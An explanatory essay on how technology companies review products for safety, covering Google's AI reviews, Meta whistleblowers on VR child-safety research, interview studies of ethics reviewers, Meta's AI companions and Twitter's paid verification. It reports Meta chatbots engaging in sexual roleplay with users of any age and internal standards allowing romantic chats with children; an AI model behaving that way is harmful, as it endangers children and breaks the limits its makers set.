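Google later widened its written rules. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) said that the company conducted AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects (those that produce text, images or other content), and that it had completed more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before. This policy would end voluntary review for generative AI, but it still named a kind of technology, so Google would have to amend it again when the next kind arrived.

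Google still had problems after it widened the scope of review. By then it had decided to allow photorealistic images of people, with testing and filters, partly to help small businesses and creators. In February 2024, it paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a public backlash. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Under the 2023 rule the feature should have had a review, so either Google didn't follow the rule or the review missed the problem.

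The former employee who spoke to Fox also described how limited a review could be. Reviewers could ask to test a product, but its team could refuse. Teams requested reviews through an online form that sent no alerts, and requests had no deadline unless someone specified that a launch was near. These details come from one person's account. Google has since disbanded the Responsible Innovation team. In *Building for our AI future*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced further changes to the company's responsible AI work.

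In its February 2026 report, Google describes a broader process that no longer singles out generative AI. Before any model or product launches, staff evaluate its risks and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Experts also review AI launches. If the process works as described, Google no longer relies on a new product's managers to ask for a review, and the product doesn't have to resemble an older one to qualify.

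This description doesn't define a launch. A company could count a product as launched when the first outsider uses it, or only when the company drops the word "experiment," and under the second definition Bard's release would still fall outside the rule. It is also unclear how Google decides which applications need the most expert attention. Google says that the forum at its AI lab "approves" model releases, but only that other forums and experts review applications, so it is hard to tell who could refuse an application. Google's published safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in models, but a chatbot can give fatal diving advice even when its model is well below those thresholds.

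The public description doesn't make clear whether an expert reviewer could stop a group from offering a new kind of assistant as a limited preview if it used a model Google had already approved. Google may have internal rules that settle this.

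## When reviewers cannot gather evidence: child safety in Meta's virtual reality

Google's reviewers could see what was wrong with Bard because employees had typed questions into it and shared its answers. Evidence about a new product is often harder to get. The product has no history of accidents and complaints to suggest which harms to look for, and measures designed for older products may miss the harms it causes. Written records of harm also create legal risk, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody makes them.

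In September 2025, six current and former researchers at Meta accused the company of blocking, altering and deleting research on children in virtual reality. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, said they had filed a disclosure with Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified before a Senate subcommittee. A week later, ten senators sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter, which Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published. The letter's footnotes cite internal documents for some allegations and only the researchers' declarations for others.

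### Why Instagram's measures did not fit a headset

A virtual-reality (VR) headset covers the wearer's eyes and ears and replaces the surroundings with a three-dimensional world. In Horizon Worlds, Meta's main social app for its headsets, people control virtual bodies, called avatars, and talk aloud to whoever is nearby. Moderating these encounters is a different task from moderating written posts:

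| Question | Written post | Live encounter in a headset |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The company has the exact words and can read them later | Speech and gestures are gone unless someone recorded them |
| Did it break a rule? | A moderator can often tell from the text | A moderator may also need the tone of voice, who stood where and who followed whom |
| How common is it? | Staff can sample stored posts | Staff have to survey users or spend time in the app |
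| Who was involved? | An account with a history | Possibly a child using a parent's headset and account |
| How can the company stop it? | Remove the post before more people read it | Interrupt the encounter while it is happening |

Cayce Savage told senators that other users can corner a child's avatar, or come up behind it and whisper (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). A transcript would leave out the cornering, and the whispered words might look harmless on their own.

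Both researchers said Meta nevertheless reused Instagram's methods. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) recalled that staff who transferred from Instagram brought its six-month development cycle and often struggled to see why a headset needed different protections. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) wrote that when he raised concerns about showing Instagram content inside the headset, managers replied that the feed would use "the same ranking from Instagram." He also said Meta considered it "too difficult" to build tools that let users stop abusive audio in real time, although other companies had them.

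Measuring harm in VR was still possible. In early 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, recorded 100 visits to popular areas of Horizon Worlds, which was then open only to adults. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Hidden Harms* (2026) includes the study. Researchers counted a user as a minor if the user gave an age under 18 or if two researchers agreed that the user sounded younger than 15. They found minors in 66 of the recordings and 19 incidents of adults harassing or abusing them. Judging age by voice is imprecise, and the popular areas may not represent the whole app. But the study needed at most about eight hours of footage, because no visit lasted more than five minutes.

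Sattizahn surveyed headset users and reported that 44% had experienced harm in the previous three weeks (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Much of this was rudeness, but 23% of women and 9% of men reported verbal sexual advances.

If a company stops asking Instagram users about harm, it can still examine their posts. In virtual reality, most of the evidence comes from asking users or being present in the virtual space, so limiting researchers' questions removes more of the evidence.

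### Opening the headsets to ten-year-olds

Meta acquired its VR business, Oculus, in 2014, and employees soon noticed children using the headsets. In 2017 one wrote on an internal message board, "We have a child problem." Senator Marsha Blackburn read out the post in the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), which draws on the *Washington Post*'s reporting, reports that an employee also estimated in 2017 that 80 to 90% of users in some virtual rooms were underage. Savage says Meta had no researcher dedicated to children's safety in its VR software until it hired her for the role in 2022.

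According to the senators' letter, executives had decided by 2022 to lower the minimum age for headsets from 13 to 10, a plan called Project Salsa. Savage says that before this decision Meta had studied only the headset hardware, not whether VR content was suitable for younger children. The senators make the same point but cite no document, so the only support for it is the researchers' accounts. Savage also asked to do research with children aged 10 to 12 for the project. She says the lawyers took months to identify a way to allow it and never gave permission.

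The evidence for Meta's motives is better. Sattizahn cites an internal overview of Project Salsa that the researchers gave to Congress. He says Meta described the lower minimum age in that overview as an "alternative" response to FTC pressure over underage accounts, and mentioned growth and retention as benefits. Meta told the *Post* that it chose the age of 10 to offer age-appropriate content.

Meta could have had all these motives at once. Children who were already using adult accounts might well be safer on accounts designed for them. But those accounts help only the children who switch, and according to an internal document cited by the senators, 57.5% of teenagers on Meta's headsets lie about their age.

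### What researchers could ask

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, disclosed internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers' mental health. Meta then tightened its control over sensitive studies. The senators cite internal documents as evidence of a "Social Issues Protocol" that required additional review of research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and child trafficking. They cite documents and declarations to support the claim that lawyers routinely altered, blocked or shut down work on teen safety.

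Savage told senators that a lawyer reviewed everything she planned to share with anyone except her manager, and that she was not allowed to investigate what kinds of harm children experienced in VR. She read public app reviews instead. According to internal documents that the senators cite, Horizon drew the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and pedophilia. The number of complaints partly reflects how many people used the app.

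Sattizahn says a company lawyer made him remove survey questions about emotion and psychological well-being after his research linked VR to psychological harm, especially among women. He told senators in written answers that when he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany, in which a teenager told the researchers that strangers in VR regularly made sexual advances to his sibling, who was under ten. Sattizahn testified that Meta demanded he erase the evidence. The senators cite only two declarations to support the claim that such reports were deleted, and one of them is Sattizahn's own.

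Meta neither confirmed nor denied the events in Germany to the *Post*. It said that privacy law requires companies to delete information from children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn and Savage answer that the mother was in the interview and consented, and that the team collected nothing that identified the child. A recording of the family might still have identified him, which could have given Meta a reason to delete the recording, but not an anonymous note that a child under ten had received sexual advances. A reviewer would need little more than that note.

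Meta also canceled Project Horton, a study of how to get more accurate information about users' ages, after approving it and giving it a budget. In a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, Sattizahn gave a secondhand account that managers had indicated only Zuckerberg had the authority to cancel it. Meta said research leaders dropped the study because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved the study.

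### Meta's reply

Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the researchers' examples were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Meta said it never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that its lawyers advise researchers but do not approve studies, reject them or edit results. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its VR platforms since 2022.

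That is about four studies a month, but the researchers don't claim that Meta stopped all such research. Sattizahn says that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of the studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe. Savage points out that Meta can approve a study and never conduct it, as happened with Project Horton. The total also doesn't show how many studies involved children aged 10 to 12, or how many Meta finished before deciding to admit them.

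Meta's complaint about selection still deserves some weight. Six people chose which documents to hand over, and Sattizahn has reason to resent the company, which, according to Senator Chuck Grassley, fired him six months after he raised concerns that it was violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. But selective examples mainly mislead readers about how often something happened, so the complaint is a weaker answer to the claim that Meta deleted evidence from a particular interview.

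### Court rulings on the lawyers' advice

Records of harm can end up in court. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial* reports that jurors watched Zuckerberg answer questions about numerous findings by Meta's own researchers. The legal risk can be greatest for the first report on a new product, because afterward the company can no longer say it didn't know. But ignorance is not a safe defense, since people can sue a company for failing to test what it sells.

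The District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta has produced independent support for part of the researchers' account. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams reviewed four documents, dated November 2022 to July 2023, in which Meta researchers relayed lawyers' advice about studies of teenagers. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* says the lawyers told researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" their research in order to reduce Meta's liability.

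A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause, which is well short of finding that misconduct took place, and her order doesn't mention VR. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

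The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the order in July 2026. It held that Williams had not made a "clear and indisputable error," a hard standard for Meta to meet, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Federal judges in California have ruled the other way. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported in January that one had refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to Meta documents about research on young users. In June a magistrate judge protected messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered the company to hand over more versions of the deck, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026).

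The California rulings decide who may see the advice, not whether it was good for users. Some advice about what to put in writing is routine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which opposes Williams's order, cites an article for corporate lawyers titled "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell."

### A new product or a company-wide policy?

Meta may have suppressed this research because VR was new and important to its plans. Savage says Meta was moving money and staff from Instagram to Reality Labs, its headset division, when she joined the division in January 2022. Sattizahn says managers told him that Meta would open Horizon Worlds to children, and to people on phones and computers, without safety research because it wanted to "boost user engagement."

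Alternatively, Meta may have changed how it handled sensitive research on every product after Haugen's disclosure. The Social Issues Protocol applied by subject, regardless of product, and the D.C. documents concern teenagers on Meta's platforms generally. Instagram's youth team had helped develop Project Horton, so the cancellation affected Instagram too. In a 2021 email, Zuckerberg suggested that Meta do less research into how its platforms harm users and cited Apple as a model, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*.

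The company-wide policy better explains what the lawyers did, but it can't explain why Meta went from 2014 to 2021 without a researcher dedicated to children's safety in VR, despite employees' warnings. When the legal screening began, Instagram already had stored posts and years of studies, including those that Haugen disclosed, while VR had very little. The same policy could therefore leave reviewers of the newer product with much less evidence, even if nobody had singled it out.

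Meta's records of research proposals could help separate the two explanations. If lawyers rejected or rewrote studies of teenage bullying more often for VR than for Instagram, that would suggest they treated VR differently. Similar rates for both products, with a similar rise after 2021, would suggest the company-wide policy was responsible. The comparison would have to match subjects and age groups, because research involving children under 13 carries extra legal risk on any product. Examining a new product that mattered little to Meta's strategy would also help, since VR was both new and important.

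The senators gave Meta until October 15, 2025, to provide some of these records. They asked for every research application under the Social Issues Protocol that concerned minors, the reasons for any rejection or required change, and the names of those who decided. A before-and-after comparison would also need proposals from before the protocol existed.

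## Reviewers without formal power: what interview studies found

Meta's lawyers and managers could limit what researchers asked. Another problem, at many technology companies, is that the people who find a problem can't make a product group fix it. Two interview studies describe how such reviewers worked in the early 2020s, mostly before generative AI became the industry's main product. The studies cover ordinary projects at many companies, not just the launches that became scandals. Because the participants are anonymous, outsiders can't check their accounts against documents.

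### Ethics entrepreneurs

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four were machine-learning staff with no ethics role, who could describe how ethics workers were seen by colleagues. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They approached more than 150 people for interviews, but many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

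Ethics workers mostly found product staff agreeable, but they had little support from senior management. As a result, they had no authority over launches, couldn't require early review and had no budget for fixes, so they had to win support person by person. Ali and colleagues call them ethics entrepreneurs, adapting a sociological term for people who try to change an organization from within by building coalitions.

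The work took a lot of tact. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out whose opinion counted on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some teams engaged seriously, while others acknowledged a criticism and said they would do nothing about it. Ethics workers sometimes gave up on unreceptive teams and spent their time with willing ones, which did not necessarily have the riskiest products.

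Launch dates and company targets were both obstacles. Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large company, said vice presidents were sometimes unwilling to back the ethics team if that meant delaying a product. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw anyone find such proof. It would be even harder to find for a new product, which has no past data.

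Speaking up was also risky, because promotions depended on launches and metrics. Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said the people most committed to the work often came from marginalized groups. She described having to respond diplomatically to hostile reactions. When an objection depends on one employee's willingness to risk a career, the same flaw may delay one launch but not another.

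### Finding a problem without being able to fix it

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, studied whether companies' ethics procedures changed their products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that mainly sell to businesses. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers, and five were contractors or volunteers.

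Some of these companies had release procedures that included an ethics review alongside the privacy and security reviews. One team started with an optional process and had to keep "banging on virtual doors" to get people to use it, until senior managers made it compulsory. But a compulsory review did not make the reviewers' findings binding. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures recalled being told three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

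Participants had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem requires little from a product team, whereas fixing it competes with features and deadlines. But even measurement depended on the product team's help. One participant said that product teams had given ethics staff test access that did not match what customers would get, and that the only effective way to audit the product was to write scripts that collected data from it. A reviewer who tests the wrong version can easily approve a product that fails in use. The mismatch was not necessarily deliberate, since other participants said that product teams generally neglected testing tools and that companies often kept poor records of their own models.

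Four participants described product teams that made ethics decisions without consulting them. Sometimes this happened because the company was disorganized, but some product teams resented outsiders telling them what was right for their platform. Ethics staff occasionally had to rebuild safeguards that these teams had designed alone. In a separate dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and easy to sell, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

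Ethics staff responded by asking for less and concentrating on the risks most likely to bring lawsuits or bad publicity. They could not examine everything, and one product manager said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Two participants said that the company already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI launches but had not made fixing them a priority.

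Legal requirements were the strongest argument available. If a lawyer said regulation required a change, one participant explained, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Researchers at Meta said lawyers had used similar influence to restrict their work. For a fairness problem that carried no legal risk and was costly to fix, another participant said, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product a company can release.

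Ethics teams also prioritized the most widely used products, where they could show that their work affected many people. This probably puts new product lines at a disadvantage, because they start with few users. Teams made exceptions for small products that were easy to fix and for products already in crisis, but neither exception would help a complicated product before launch.

### Does a reviewer's influence carry over to a new group?

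Reviewers who rely on personal trust can influence only the people who trust them. At the hypothetical messaging company, a safety reviewer who spent three years earning the trust of the app's product manager has to start again with the chatbot's manager, just when the chatbot group is rushing to launch.

This mechanism is an inference from the two studies, neither of which followed a new product group or compared new groups with old ones. The closest evidence concerns reorganizations. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't get knowledge that might have stopped him from repeating old projects. Ali and colleagues also raise the possibility that reorganizations could break up the relationships ethics workers relied on. Ahlawat and colleagues found that arrangements with product teams varied by project, and that the teams willing to cooperate were often those with a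 personal interest in ethics and some spare time. Access depended on individuals, but the study does not establish how long it takes to build access to a new group.

Many product managers may not know whom to contact. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew personally at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six people are far too few to generalize from, but the result fits the idea that teams don't know about reviewers who haven't yet approached them.

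Trust in reviewers may also carry over to new groups better than this account suggests. A company can staff a new group with managers who already know the reviewers. Some ethics teams built a reputation among people they had never worked with by running workshops and publicizing their results. A better test would compare how long new and established groups make reviewers wait for access, and how much of the reviewers' advice they follow.

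Reviewers could rely less on trust by attaching their work to processes that were already required. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners at 17 companies, some of whom "piggybacked" in this way, for instance by adding fairness work to privacy assessments. A new group has to complete a mandatory privacy assessment even if it knows nobody on the fairness team. But this method reaches only products that need a privacy assessment, and participants worried that such tactics might compromise their values in the long run.

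### What changed with generative AI

These studies are now mainly a record of how review worked before companies reorganized around generative AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The early ones mostly describe individual advocates who improvised, while those published since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, more regular fairness testing and, at some companies, mandatory checklists and internal audits.

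More than 120 of the 161 papers, including recent ones, report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Formal review boards remain fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority. These are counts of papers, not companies, so they can't establish how common a problem is. Researchers also relied heavily on what people told them, with interviews as the main method in 106 of the studies and controlled experiments in only two. Most studies concerned older predictive systems. Deng, Balayn and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside frontier labs.

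More recently, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 American product managers who used generative AI at work or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. Ethics workers had described product managers as the people with the power to decide. The managers disagreed, saying they upheld standards set by senior leaders. Some at larger companies assumed that another team was handling the ethical questions. One, whom the researchers call Peter, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

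If the reviewer thinks the product manager will decide, and the product manager thinks someone else already has, a product can launch without anyone having made the decision. This seems especially likely in a new group, where no past dispute has settled who is in charge.

Only 14% of those surveyed had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The odds of having done it were about fourteen times higher among people whose companies had a generative AI policy, after accounting for company size and industry. The policy may not have caused the testing, because companies that take the risks seriously may be more likely both to have a policy and to test. The survey also doesn't measure how many AI products went untested, because only half of the respondents were product managers and some may only have used a chatbot at work.

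Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm or did closely related work. Eleven said testing started only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding could force expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. The same tester described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. The study is weak evidence about American companies, because China has different rules and some participants worked at universities or external testing firms. But the American studies also describe late testing by people with little standing.

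The newer research suggests that companies now put reviewers in contact with product groups more routinely, but there is much less evidence that reviewers have gained the power to stop a launch.

### What product teams say about reviewers

Most of these accounts come from reviewers, who have an obvious interest in blaming product teams. Product teams have complaints too, and some are fair.

Product teams object to getting major advice late in a project. Gabriel, an ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues, understood their annoyance but wondered why they had gone to ethics review so late. A veto at the end of development would make this worse, because teams would learn of problems when they were most expensive to fix. A compulsory assessment at the start would help much more. A few participants worked at companies with such an assessment, which sent sensitive products to a committee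 for approval, and they generally liked it.

Formal power helps least with the complaint that ethical principles are vague. When ethics workers introduced engineers to tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%. Often nobody could tell them. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% of respondents cited a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge. Giving reviewers a veto without clear criteria would let them block a launch for reasons the product group could not have anticipated.

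Somebody has to turn the principles into requirements for a particular product, as Microsoft's ethics and society team did. In the 17-company study, practitioners often did this work outside their job descriptions and without recognition. Very precise rules are easy to apply but can miss problems they don't cover. One tester in China worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. That list would not help a tester notice that a companion chatbot was encouraging a lonely teenager to stay up all night.

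Finally, ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that some product teams believed they knew their own products best and could therefore make the best-informed decisions about ethics. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products." He was right that small teams lack the capacity, but he also said ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, even though academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

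A right to see documentation and test the version that customers will use would address part of this complaint, but reviewers would still need the time and skill to use that access. Not knowing a system too well also has some value. A tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that coworkers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to search for faults along the same lines, which made them less creative.

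Several reviewers interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues did not want the final say. They saw their job as providing information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This division of labor is reasonable only if product managers are also accountable for harm the product causes.

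## Who makes the final decision: Meta's AI companions and privacy reviews

Many reviewers can only give advice, and some prefer it that way. This works well until a reviewer objects and the product manager wants to launch anyway. Court filings describe how one such dispute ended at Meta in 2024, when safety staff objected to parts of the company's plans for AI companions. In 2025 Meta also changed its review process to let product teams make more of the final decisions about risk.

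### Advice, delay, veto and appeal

Reviewers can have four kinds of right over a launch:

- A right to advise lets the reviewer give an opinion, which the person in charge of the launch may ignore.
- A right to delay lets the reviewer hold the launch for a limited time.
- A veto lets the reviewer refuse the launch, so the product group can't proceed without the reviewer's approval.
- A right to appeal lets whoever loses the argument take it to a more senior person, who has to hear it and decide.

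Suppose that two weeks before launch, the safety reviewer at the hypothetical messaging company discovers that the chatbot flirts with an account registered to a thirteen-year-old. The reviewer wants a switch that lets parents turn the bot off. Engineers would need eight weeks to build it, and the head of the chatbot group wants to launch on time.

| Reviewer's right | What the reviewer does | Likely result |
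|---|---|---|
| Advise | Writes a memo recommending the switch | The group launches on time without it |
| Delay for up to four weeks | Holds the launch | The group launches four weeks late, with a hasty filter for flirting and no switch |
| Veto | Refuses to approve the bot for teenagers | The group launches on time for adults, and teenagers wait for the switch |
| Appeal | Takes the dispute to the chief executive | The chief executive decides, and can't later claim not to have known |

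The group makes a better offer when the reviewer has a veto because it needs the reviewer's agreement. The reviewer gets the switch without stopping the launch for adults. The right to delay achieves less in this example because the group can wait for the delay to end.

The rights also differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a product needs the reviewer's approval, it stays unreleased until the reviewer responds. Under the other three rights, the launch goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, and a reviewer who has never heard of a new product can't object to it.

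None of these rights binds a chief executive, who can usually overrule or replace any reviewer. A veto therefore only constrains people below the chief executive, and the outcome of an appeal depends on who hears it. At Google, the dispute over Bard went up to senior leaders, who approved the launch.

### The request for parental controls

Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play characters and hold personal conversations, in early 2024. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already suing the company over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and he obtained employees' messages about the chatbots. The messages became public on January 26, 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes them.

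In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI companions under 18, writing that it was not "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked in an email whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for."

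Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have agreed with part of this. In February an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romantic interactions with underage characters, and that Meta should block explicit conversations at least for younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a meeting on February 20, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted Meta to stress "general principles of choice and non-censorship."

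Safety staff had less success with parental controls. In March an employee wrote that they had pushed hard for a way to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision." In the same exchange, two employees discussed work on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents." He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage companions for romance. Stone has a point, because Zuckerberg apparently sided with the safety staff on the question Sinha raised.

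His reply doesn't address the parental controls. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative said parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that the company had announced more tools in October 2025. But seeing that a child is talking to a chatbot is much less useful to a parent than being able to turn the chatbot off.

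The evidence that Zuckerberg personally rejected the controls is weaker than the headlines suggest. He wrote none of the messages the state cited. The employee was reporting what the generative AI leaders said he had decided, and those leaders had a reason to invoke his name because doing so ended the argument. He may have made a narrower decision than they described, or only postponed the controls. Mira Murati's testimony about Sam Altman and OpenAI's safety board described a similar problem. Employees who hear that someone powerful has already decided usually can't check whether that's true. A formal right to appeal would have let Meta's safety staff get an answer from Zuckerberg himself.

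In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it could finish a new version with parental controls. A veto over teenage access would have had roughly the same result in early 2024, nearly two years sooner. People outside the company had asked for even more. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, reminded Zuckerberg in a letter that in September 2023 he had urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. He had also asked whether the company had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young people, and says he never got an answer.

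Meta's chatbots violated even the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly supported. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found that some portrayed sexualized underage characters and that some would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. When a company accepts a reviewer's recommendation, somebody still needs to test whether the product follows it.

### The New Mexico verdict

In the first phase of New Mexico's case against Meta, which led to a $375 million judgment, jurors found that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Moon (2026) reported in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* that the judge had ruled Meta a public nuisance. He also ordered changes to its platforms, including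 better age verification and limits on how chatbots can interact with children, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The $942 million total equals about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was around $60 billion. A penalty that size would do little to change a chief executive's mind about a product he considers important. In October, PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported a far larger penalty in a separate case, for deceiving Facebook users about privacy.

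The child safety verdict doesn't establish who turned down the parental controls. New Mexico sued in December 2023, before Meta released its AI companions, and the jury's findings concern Meta's platforms generally.

The trial also revealed results from Meta's internal tests. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that the product that failed had not been released. This evidence could count for or against Meta, which had these results to hand over only because it had tested the product. If Meta held the product back because of the results, then its testers found the problem and the company acted on it, but the tests may have made no difference if it had another reason.

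### Paid verification at Twitter

Twitter's launch of paid verification in November 2022 followed a similar course in a little over a week. Elon Musk had just bought the company and wanted to sell its blue check mark, which until then had shown that Twitter had verified an account's owner. Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* describes a seven-page warning that the trust and safety team circulated on November 1. The team put the impersonation of world leaders, advertisers and election officials in its highest risk category.

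The team presented the document to Esther Crawford, a director of product management, and Musk also got a briefing. Crawford seemed sympathetic, according to Platformer's sources, but refused every suggestion that would delay the launch. The team did win an "official" badge for some well-known accounts, which didn't require a delay.

When the team wrote its warning, Musk was considering a price of $99 a year. He then changed it to $8 a month, which is almost the same over a year but let a prankster start for only $8.

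Twitter launched the service on November 9 and stopped new sign-ups the next evening, after a wave of impersonation. A fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin would be free, and Twitter took six hours to remove the post. Eli Lilly paused its advertising. Yoel Roth, who had led trust and safety, said in Engadget's *Twitter's former head of safety says platform is less safe* that the launch "went exactly off the rails in the way that we anticipated."

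Twitter also seems to have skipped a different review. According to a government court filing reported by Fortune (2023), the company launched so quickly, on Musk's orders, that nobody conducted the usual security and privacy review.

Roth had no veto at Twitter before Musk took over, and he lost arguments then too. In an interview with Poynter (2023), he recalled recommending in 2020 that Twitter take no action against a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. His boss disagreed, and Twitter restricted the story, then reversed the decision 24 hours later. Roth had led an organization of 220 people, but he could only make recommendations on hard questions.

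### Standards that the reviewers approved

The safety staff at Meta and Twitter saw the danger but lost the argument. In the case of Meta's chatbots, reviewers had every chance to object to the written standards that failed, but reportedly approved them. The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Reuters revealed it in August 2025, in a report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, the company's chief ethicist was among those who approved it.

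The standards permitted romantic conversations with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had evidently considered sexual content involving children and chosen where to draw the line, so the passage is hard to explain as a slip. Stone said it was an error, but Meta removed it only after Reuters asked about it. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Another representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals and not policy, but an example works much like a policy if contractors use it to judge a chatbot's answers.

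Experienced reviewers might have signed off on the 200 pages without studying every example, or somebody might have added the examples afterward. Markey asked Meta how examples got into the document, who approved them and whether the staff who attack its chatbots to find weaknesses used the same standards. The last question matters because testers using a bad rulebook would record a bad answer as a pass.

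The reviewers might also have read the passage and accepted it because they were used to judging what people post. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user's troubling post is different from the platform producing one itself. Social media companies had argued for years about how much offensive speech to tolerate from users, and Zuckerberg's reported appeal to "choice and non-censorship" belongs to that argument. It makes less sense for a chatbot, because nobody is censored when a company declines to write something. The standards also generally prohibited hate speech but let the chatbot write arguments demeaning people by race, an exception that fits this explanation.

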